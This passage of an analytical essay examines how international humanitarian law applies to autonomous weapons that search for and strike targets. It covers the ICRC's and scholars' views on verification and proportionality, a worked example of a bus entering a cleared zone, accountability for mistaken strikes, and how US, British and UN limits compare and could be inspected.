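| Individuation | The weapon confirms one radar and dives at it immediately | The weapon ranks the vehicles it finds, chooses one and tracks it until impact |

The SPICE-like weapon's task is harder because it relies on a visual proxy for military status and has to track the vehicle it chooses. Sari suggests that if the weapon adjusted its own profiles or certainty standard during use, it could start changing the legal characterisation instead of applying it.

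The table's third row is open to an objection. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, but destroying it again may offer no advantage. People can decide in advance that working enemy tanks are lawful targets, but not whether a particular tank will still qualify at the time of the strike. Sari's own argument about categories supports this objection. Either part of the legal characterisation has to happen after activation, or people have to choose conditions in which such cases are very unlikely.

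### Must people decide before activation?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. People must therefore decide this before they activate an autonomous weapon. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, much as some rules on attacks apply to a mine from the moment someone lays it.

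The user must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and account for reasonably foreseeable changes after launch. Under this view, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user did not know what else might trigger it.

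Sari has two objections. First, he doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones. When a weapon compares a signal with its library and rejects a poor match, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are part of the legal duty. Second, he argues that nobody can classify a particular object before activating the weapon, because the weapon hasn't found it yet. If only people may classify objects, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't.

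The ICRC could reply that people can sometimes check every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will choose. Suppose six missile launchers are moving around a fenced desert compound that nothing else can enter. A commander who has verified all six has verified the target, whichever one the weapon attacks. Sari's objection applies when the zone may contain objects that nobody has examined, which is also when a search weapon is most useful.

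For those zones, the ICRC asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty about the weapon's effects. This leaves the weapon to make the final match, so Sari describes the division of work between people and the weapon more accurately. But the ICRC is right that people need good grounds, before launch, for expecting the weapon to match correctly. It also wants people to keep collecting information after activation where feasible, and to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful.

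Sari and the ICRC differ more over speed. Sari thinks people must do the checking if this is feasible and they are more reliable than a machine, other things being equal. But if the delay would destroy the military advantage, he would let a machine perform all four tasks, provided it met the required standard of certainty and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC replies, in effect, that an attacker can't choose a very fast weapon and then use its speed as an excuse for skipping human checks. If a slower weapon would let people intervene and protect civilians better, the law may require the attacker to use it. An army hunting a parked lorry usually has a slower option, unlike a ship under missile attack.

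### If the machine has to decide

Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, also concludes that the Protocol doesn't reserve these tasks for people. In a passage Sari quotes, he considers a weapon that determines what to attack when nobody could have ensured beforehand that the attack would be lawful. In that case, he writes, the system must "of necessity" make the legal determinations.

This settles who would have to do the work, but not whether a machine can. In an earlier book, *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2016), Boothby thought autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to comply with targeting law for the foreseeable future, except in unusual areas without civilians. In his slides on the newer book, he asks whether AI will recognise when a case is doubtful and apply the legal rule for such cases. He also distinguishes testing what a system *can* do from testing what it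 *will* do.

Sari argues that a weapon can apply the rule on doubt by holding its attack whenever its confidence is too low. This works only if confidence falls when the weapon is likely to be wrong. A learned recogniser may give an unfamiliar object, such as a combine harvester, a high confidence score, and the weapon could then attack it while still following the rule.

A person's legal status can be even harder to recognise than an object's, because it can change within seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering must not be attacked, but the ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Sensor data may also look much the same whether a soldier is raising a rifle to fire or putting it down.

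The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that select people as targets wouldn't pose a significant risk of legal violations. Using many such weapons might also breach the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. If a Russian soldier had tried to surrender during the reported Bakhmut test, only the software could have responded, and there is no evidence in the accounts that it was able to.

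### Proportionality after activation

Even an attack on a lawful target may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has chosen its target, because nobody can assess whether the harm would be excessive without knowing which object the weapon will strike and what surrounds it. Boothby would start the assessment slightly earlier, while the system is still determining whether it has found a military objective. The ICRC wants the user to assess all possible strikes before activating the weapon.

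Military advantage can change as quickly as the danger to civilians. Destroying a radar just before an air raid may save several crews, but doing so an hour after the raid may achieve much less. The ICRC allows users to consider several strikes together if they belong to one attack with defined limits, such as an attack on an air-defence system's radars. Otherwise, each strike needs its own justification. A commander couldn't justify harm from a chance attack on a lone tank by citing the importance of winning the war.

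Sari gives three ways to handle proportionality after the weapon has chosen a target.

The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment. This takes time and requires a working link. In the earlier timing example, haze left the operator too little time to judge what the vehicle was. Working out who might be in the houses nearby would take longer, and the camera may not show them.

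Software might automate part of the proportionality assessment by counting visible people and estimating blast damage, but the law has no formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive. Developers who programmed a weapon to accept one expected civilian death for each rocket launcher would be making a moral judgement months in advance, without knowing whether the launcher was about to fire on a city or was broken down by the road. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make the judgements required.

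**The weapon could abandon an attack** whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would remove the need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sari thinks this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, partly because civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians. Suppose a warhead causes damage within 50 metres, and the weapon disengages if any building is that close to the target. If buildings are scattered at random, with 20 per square kilometre, it can still attack about 85% of the targets it finds. With 1,000 per square kilometre, as a town might have, it can attack fewer than one in 2,000. An enemy could also protect its launchers by parking them beside houses. The weapon would still endanger any civilians it failed to detect.

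Disengaging is probably the easiest of these requirements to test, since testers can check whether the weapon stops when people or buildings are nearby. They can't check in the same way whether a machine correctly judges harm to be excessive, because experienced officers may disagree about the right answer.

Article 57(3) also affects weapons that rank several targets. If attacking any one of them would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A priority rule that always picks the nearest launcher could therefore be unlawful if another launcher of equal value stands in an empty field. Here too, Sari argues that people can't fully meet the obligation before the weapon has found and ranked the targets.

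### A bus enters a cleared zone

Suppose operators clear civilians from a circular zone with a radius of 2.5 kilometres, or about 20 square kilometres, and then launch a weapon to search it for rocket launchers for one hour. Twenty minutes after launch, a bus enters the zone. The weapon might mistake the bus for a launcher, or it might attack a real launcher just as the bus drives past.

In the ICRC's view, the commander should have asked before launch whether a bus could foreseeably arrive. If an open road leads into the zone, a bus is foreseeable even if nobody had seen one that day. The commander would have to block the road, shorten the search or not launch. If a barrier failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, people would still have to do everything feasible to stop the attack once they learned of the bus.

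The time limit then depends on how far beyond the zone observers can monitor traffic. A bus travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre each minute, so if observers know there is no traffic within 10 kilometres of the boundary, the zone should stay clear of new vehicles for about ten minutes. To allow an hour's search without roadblocks, they would need to know about all traffic within 60 kilometres. For a zone of 20 square kilometres, that means watching the roads across more than 12,000 square kilometres, so keeping the zone small helps little if the search lasts too long.

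Sari's position could permit the launch even if the road is open, as long as the weapon, or a person connected to it, can respond when the bus arrives. The area would have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon was tested, and the search could last only while the necessary checks remained reliable. If those checks depended on an operator, losing the link would have to end the attack or the search. Sari doesn't set a fixed limit on the area or duration.

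A SPICE-like weapon with a camera and a data link might let an operator see the bus and call off the attack, or it might recognise the bus and disengage on its own. Target verification is simpler with a Harpy-like weapon, but without such equipment it can do neither. People therefore have to rule out excessive harm before launching it, so for this weapon Sari's reasoning leads to much the same limits as the ICRC's.

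On Boothby's view, if nobody could rule out the bus in advance, the weapon would have to make the legal determination, which would be acceptable only if realistic tests showed that it would do so correctly. Given his earlier doubts, he would presumably want the zone to stay free of civilians for the whole search until such tests existed. His position would then lead to limits close to the ICRC's in practice, though for a different reason.

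If a weapon has done well in tests on similar roads, with buses passing real launchers and its link cut, Sari could allow it to search an open road, while the ICRC would still want civilians to be absent. The ICRC's limit is safer for current learned recognition, because performance can collapse in unfamiliar surroundings. If a future weapon passed those tests, a total ban on using it near civilians would be harder to defend, especially if the alternative was artillery.

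### Who answers for a wrong attack

Under the June 2026 draft of the GGE's text, responsibility stays with states, parties to the conflict and individuals, who cannot transfer it to a machine. But there is no violation to answer for unless someone has broken a rule. The duty of verification requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a mistaken attack may kill people without anyone breaching that duty.

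Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Boothby notes that machines can't bear it, and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the required intent and knowledge. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Criminal Law* begins from the principle that people answer only for their own acts or those of their agents, which raises the question of whose act it was when the weapon chose the bus. The ICRC's paper doesn't cover accountability, but it holds that a person always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. This suggests that the strike would be the result of that person's act, and the remaining question is what they knew and intended.

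Boothby asks whether a task was part of someone's duties, whether they did it to the required standard, and what else contributed to the outcome. For the bus, the answers could point to different people:

- **The commander** knew that buses used the road and launched an hour-long search anyway. This is the clearest case for blaming the commander, and possibly for a prosecution if they knew that the weapon would hit civilians.
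- **An intelligence officer** reported that the road was closed without checking. The commander may have relied on the report reasonably.
- **The developer** knew that the model confused buses with launchers but didn't tell the users. Product liability or contract law might fit this failure better than the law of war crimes.
- **The operator** saw the bus in time to abort but did nothing. If the system left too little time for a decision, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed or approved it.
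- **Everyone** took all feasible precautions and the weapon still hit the bus. There may be no crime, and possibly no breach of the law at all.

Command responsibility might cover some cases in which a commander didn't know about the danger but should have. But it usually concerns crimes by subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. Boothby also lists negligence claims, military discipline and official inquiries as possible responses, and says the work of procurement staff, testers and legal reviewers may matter. According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again, even after it enters service, if a software change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

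The ICRC's approach makes it easier to identify a responsible person, because whoever activates the weapon must be able to justify every foreseeable strike. Sari's approach can spread responsibility among more people. If a commander relied on the weapon to recognise buses, investigators would have to examine how that ability was tested and who judged the tests adequate. This approach may describe the causes of an accident better, but it also makes it easier for each person to blame someone else.

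Soldiers who shoot the wrong person in good faith may also escape criminal punishment, so the problem isn't unique to autonomous weapons. But a soldier can explain afterwards what they saw and why they fired. The analyst Davit Khachatryan recommends that systems keep tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. Without such records, investigators may never learn whether the model misidentified the bus as a launcher or correctly attacked a launcher beside it.

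## Limits written into national policy and international texts

Records of a strike are most useful if investigators can compare them with written limits set beforehand. The table compares the limits in a Pentagon directive, a draft by the GGE's chair, and the elements of a possible instrument that the GGE adopted in September 2026. The directive binds only the US military, and the other two texts are not binding.

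| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | GGE chair's text (December 2025) | GGE elements (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding internal policy | Only proposed, and the limits below say "should" | Adopted by consensus, but not binding |
| Kind of target | No kind excluded | Limited types, and only "military objects" | Not in the chair's summary |
| Area | Consistent with the commander's intentions | A defined perimeter | Not in the chair's summary |
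| Time | Consistent with the commander's intentions | Limited, with no maximum given | Not in the chair's summary |
| Number of attacks | No separate limit | Limited, with no maximum given | Not in the chair's summary |
| Changes by the system itself | Substantially different versions need new approval | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
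| Deactivation | Clear procedures for operators to switch functions off | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or similar | Not in the chair's summary |
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |

The last column is based on statements the chair and national delegates made a week after the adoption, as automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary was short, so the adopted text may include limits he didn't mention.

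### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, writes that the first version, whose drafting he led in 2012, limited only time. He concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both time and geography. He also notes that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, a stricter standard.

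Suppose a commander orders a 30-minute search of a valley, and in the 29th minute the weapon starts following a vehicle that then drives over the ridge. The weapon must stop following the vehicle or request operator input, and if jamming has cut the link, it must stop. If the commander had intended a nine-hour search of the whole province, the weapon could have followed the vehicle without breaking the rule. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so it can stop a weapon from exceeding a commander's plan but does little to prevent a plan that is too broad. An inspector could check compliance only if the commander recorded the intended area and time before launch.

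Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This sensibly guards against software updates that widen a weapon's choice of targets. However, someone has to judge when the difference is large enough, and a series of small updates might never lead to a review. An inspector could easily check whether the officials had signed, but would need to compare the versions to know whether a new approval was needed.

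Weapons exempt from this senior review include those that an operator supervises while they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacking equipment such as missiles. The exemption doesn't cover weapons meant to select people as targets, but the directive doesn't ban such weapons. The 2012 version exempted defensive weapons only when people nearby could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. Scharre notes that the 2023 version dropped this condition.

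### Whether the directive has been replaced

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 version. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

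US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident that would lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the directive's definitions over rewriting them.

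Congress could write some of these limits into law so that a defense secretary couldn't change them alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's vote doesn't bind the Pentagon.

### A doctrine that looks further ahead

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and advances by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

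If "monitoring" means that the operator can only stop an attack, the change would replace consent with a veto. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't order any unit to make the change. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is about current systems, so it doesn't contradict the new chapter, but it would be wrong if it covered older automated weapons such as the Phalanx. "Critical" also leaves room for disagreement about which decisions a person has to make. An outside inspector would have difficulty checking compliance with the doctrine because the latest public version dates from 2018.

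In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to a memo of 30 November, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

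The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Remotely piloted drones could meet that goal, so the plan doesn't depend on weapons that choose their own targets. But a headquarters under pressure to deliver may be tempted to shorten the testing that the directive's limits depend on.

### The debate in Britain and NATO

British policy has been stricter than the US directive in requiring that people always choose the targets. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that defence officials were considering lifting that requirement. One official had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

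The official's argument has some merit where an enemy can jam the link or attack too fast for people to respond. But the enemy's lack of restraint doesn't make a British weapon better at distinguishing a launcher from a lorry. If the concern is jamming, Britain could keep the rule and use weapons that can find an assigned target again without a link.

Inspectors could check the existing rule fairly easily by comparing what the weapon hit with a record, made before the attack, of which object a person chose. If people chose only a category, inspectors would also have to establish what the object was and whether it belonged to that category. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry itself might not notice if relaxing the rule led to more wrong attacks.

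### The chair's proposals at the UN

The most detailed list of limits is in the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group had agreed on its wording only provisionally. The text would prohibit the use of a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also recommends that states limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.

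None of these limits is numerical. That is defensible, because searching a small part of a town can be as risky as searching a large stretch of farmland. But a state that allowed a week-long search of a province could still claim to have limited both time and area. An inspector could check that a limit existed and that the weapon stayed within it, but the text gives no standard for deciding whether the limit was tight enough.

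The text also recommends that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would cover a weapon that enlarged its own zone or added lorries to its list of targets. It might not cover a model that gradually came to classify lorries as tanks while the list stayed the same, which is the more likely danger when a model learns in the field.

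The recommendation on deactivation has a similar gap. States could meet it with a self-destruct timer instead of a communications link, but then nobody could call off an attack if a civilian bus appeared. By contrast, the advice to use these weapons only against "military objects" may be stricter than its drafters intended. Soldiers aren't objects, so a literal reading would rule out weapons that select people as targets, which the text doesn't otherwise prohibit.

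### What survived in September

According to the chair, the adopted elements include a characterisation of these weapons, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

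Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" probably covers people who set a search zone before launch and can't intervene afterwards. The elements therefore seem to allow search zones, but it is much less clear how small or well checked a zone would have to be.

The United States and Russia secured the removal of several safeguards in the final stage, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The deleted provisions included requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that a person verify an AI-selected target before the strike.

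That last requirement is hard to reconcile with the December text, which recommended that a person assess the legal obligations but not that anyone check each object. A later draft may have gone further, or the newspaper may have overstated the earlier clause. If the requirement did cover each object, it would have ruled out using weapons like the Harpy unless a person approved each attack. States that own or want such weapons would have had an obvious reason to object.

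The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters also seems to have disappeared late. Hours before the adoption, according to the UN transcript, Turkey said it read a paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed this limit among the missing elements. Negotiators may have deleted the paragraph that evening, or weakened it so much that France no longer counted it. France also found nothing on legal reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing, or how to put accountability into practice.

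Delegates gave different explanations for these gaps. The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on issues such as when to review modified weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both may be right, since late demands leave little time for agreement. The American objection to "reliably" is harder to understand, because the presidential memorandum of June requires US military AI to be reliable. The United States may not have wanted other states to interpret a requirement it had accepted for itself.

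### Two more years of talks

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's Review Conference in November start negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the conference agreed instead to take two years to "elaborate" an instrument.

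Anews reports that the GGE will recommend the instrument's legal form and that a binding protocol remains possible. The talks could also end in a political declaration. The limits in the September elements are advisory until the talks finish.

Many states want to negotiate a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block negotiations under it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign, counts over 70 states that are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 of the convention's parties. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

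### The arguments for and against a treaty

Austria wants a treaty partly because states would otherwise interpret existing law in many different ways, as they already do with target verification. Supporters of a treaty also argue that armies are fielding these weapons faster than diplomats can agree on rules. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Switzerland would accept a combination of binding rules and political commitments, which might let states agree on the prohibitions first and leave technical details for later.

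Russia argues that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional restrictions. It also claims that the weapons could make attacks less harmful, and wants each state to decide how people exercise control. Existing law does apply, so a treaty that only repeated its rules on distinction and proportionality would add little. But a duty to record a search zone before launch, or to freeze a model during a mission, would be new. Some of these weapons might reduce harm, but Russia offered no error rates to support that claim.

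The United States also opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. In September, its delegate made a more cautious statement than Russia's, calling for a multi-year mandate, expert subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. There is a reasonable case for this, because badly chosen limits could be useless or push armies towards less precise weapons. However, voluntary exchanges would cover only what each state chose to disclose.

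Other objections concern what a treaty might lead to. India doesn't want rules that stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. Turkey opposes using the GGE's work as the basis for a binding instrument, and has said the text shouldn't require states to share source code or training data. An international inspector who couldn't see either would have to rely on tests and the records a state chose to release.

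### Could an inspector tell?

The texts compared here leave checking compliance mainly to the state that uses the weapon. The directive relies on Pentagon officials, and the chair's December text called for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. An inspector with full access to the weapon and its records could check some limits much better than others.

| Limit | What an inspector could compare | What might go unnoticed |
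|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | The approved categories and the profiles loaded on the weapon | What else a learned model accepts as a target |
| Area | The recorded zone, the weapon's log and the place of impact | People who entered the zone after the last check |
| Time | The recorded limit and the log | Intelligence that was out of date before launch |
| Number of attacks | Munitions launched, recovered and spent | Which objects they hit, if nobody examined the sites |
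| Changes by the system itself | A digital fingerprint of the software before and after a flight | Changes in a munition that exploded |
| Deactivation | A demonstration on a test range | Whether the link worked during the mission |
| Human judgement | Who approved the attack, and how long they took | Whether they looked at the picture or only at the label |

Limits on area, time and number are the easiest to check because an inspector can compare the log with a set figure. A false satellite signal could put the wrong position in the log, so the inspector also needs the place of impact as independent evidence. The requirement for human judgement is the hardest to check. An operator who spent four seconds approving each of 50 attacks probably didn't study the images, but the log wouldn't prove it, and neither "appropriate" nor "context-appropriate" sets a minimum time.

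A network of weapons and sensors poses a more basic problem, because an inspector may not know what to examine. Earlier drafts of the GGE's characterisation described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", but the adopted version refers only to a combination "operating together". Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the adopted wording could include a loose network in which one device detects a target, another validates it and a third attacks, with roles that change with the circumstances. An inspector who took apart a drone from such a network might find no software for selecting targets, because a computer elsewhere had selected them.

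The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

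These guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to estimate how common unaligned requirements are. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, the share among all projects could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It is still a bad sign that three officials didn't know about monitoring, because nobody can check most of the limits in the table without records from actual use.

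An opponent of a treaty could argue that rules nobody can verify restrain only honest states. Opposing forces can occasionally inspect a weapon that crashes on their side of the front. But Ukrainian specialists could read the Molniya drones' list of targets only because the data was unencrypted, and Russia could encrypt it in future.
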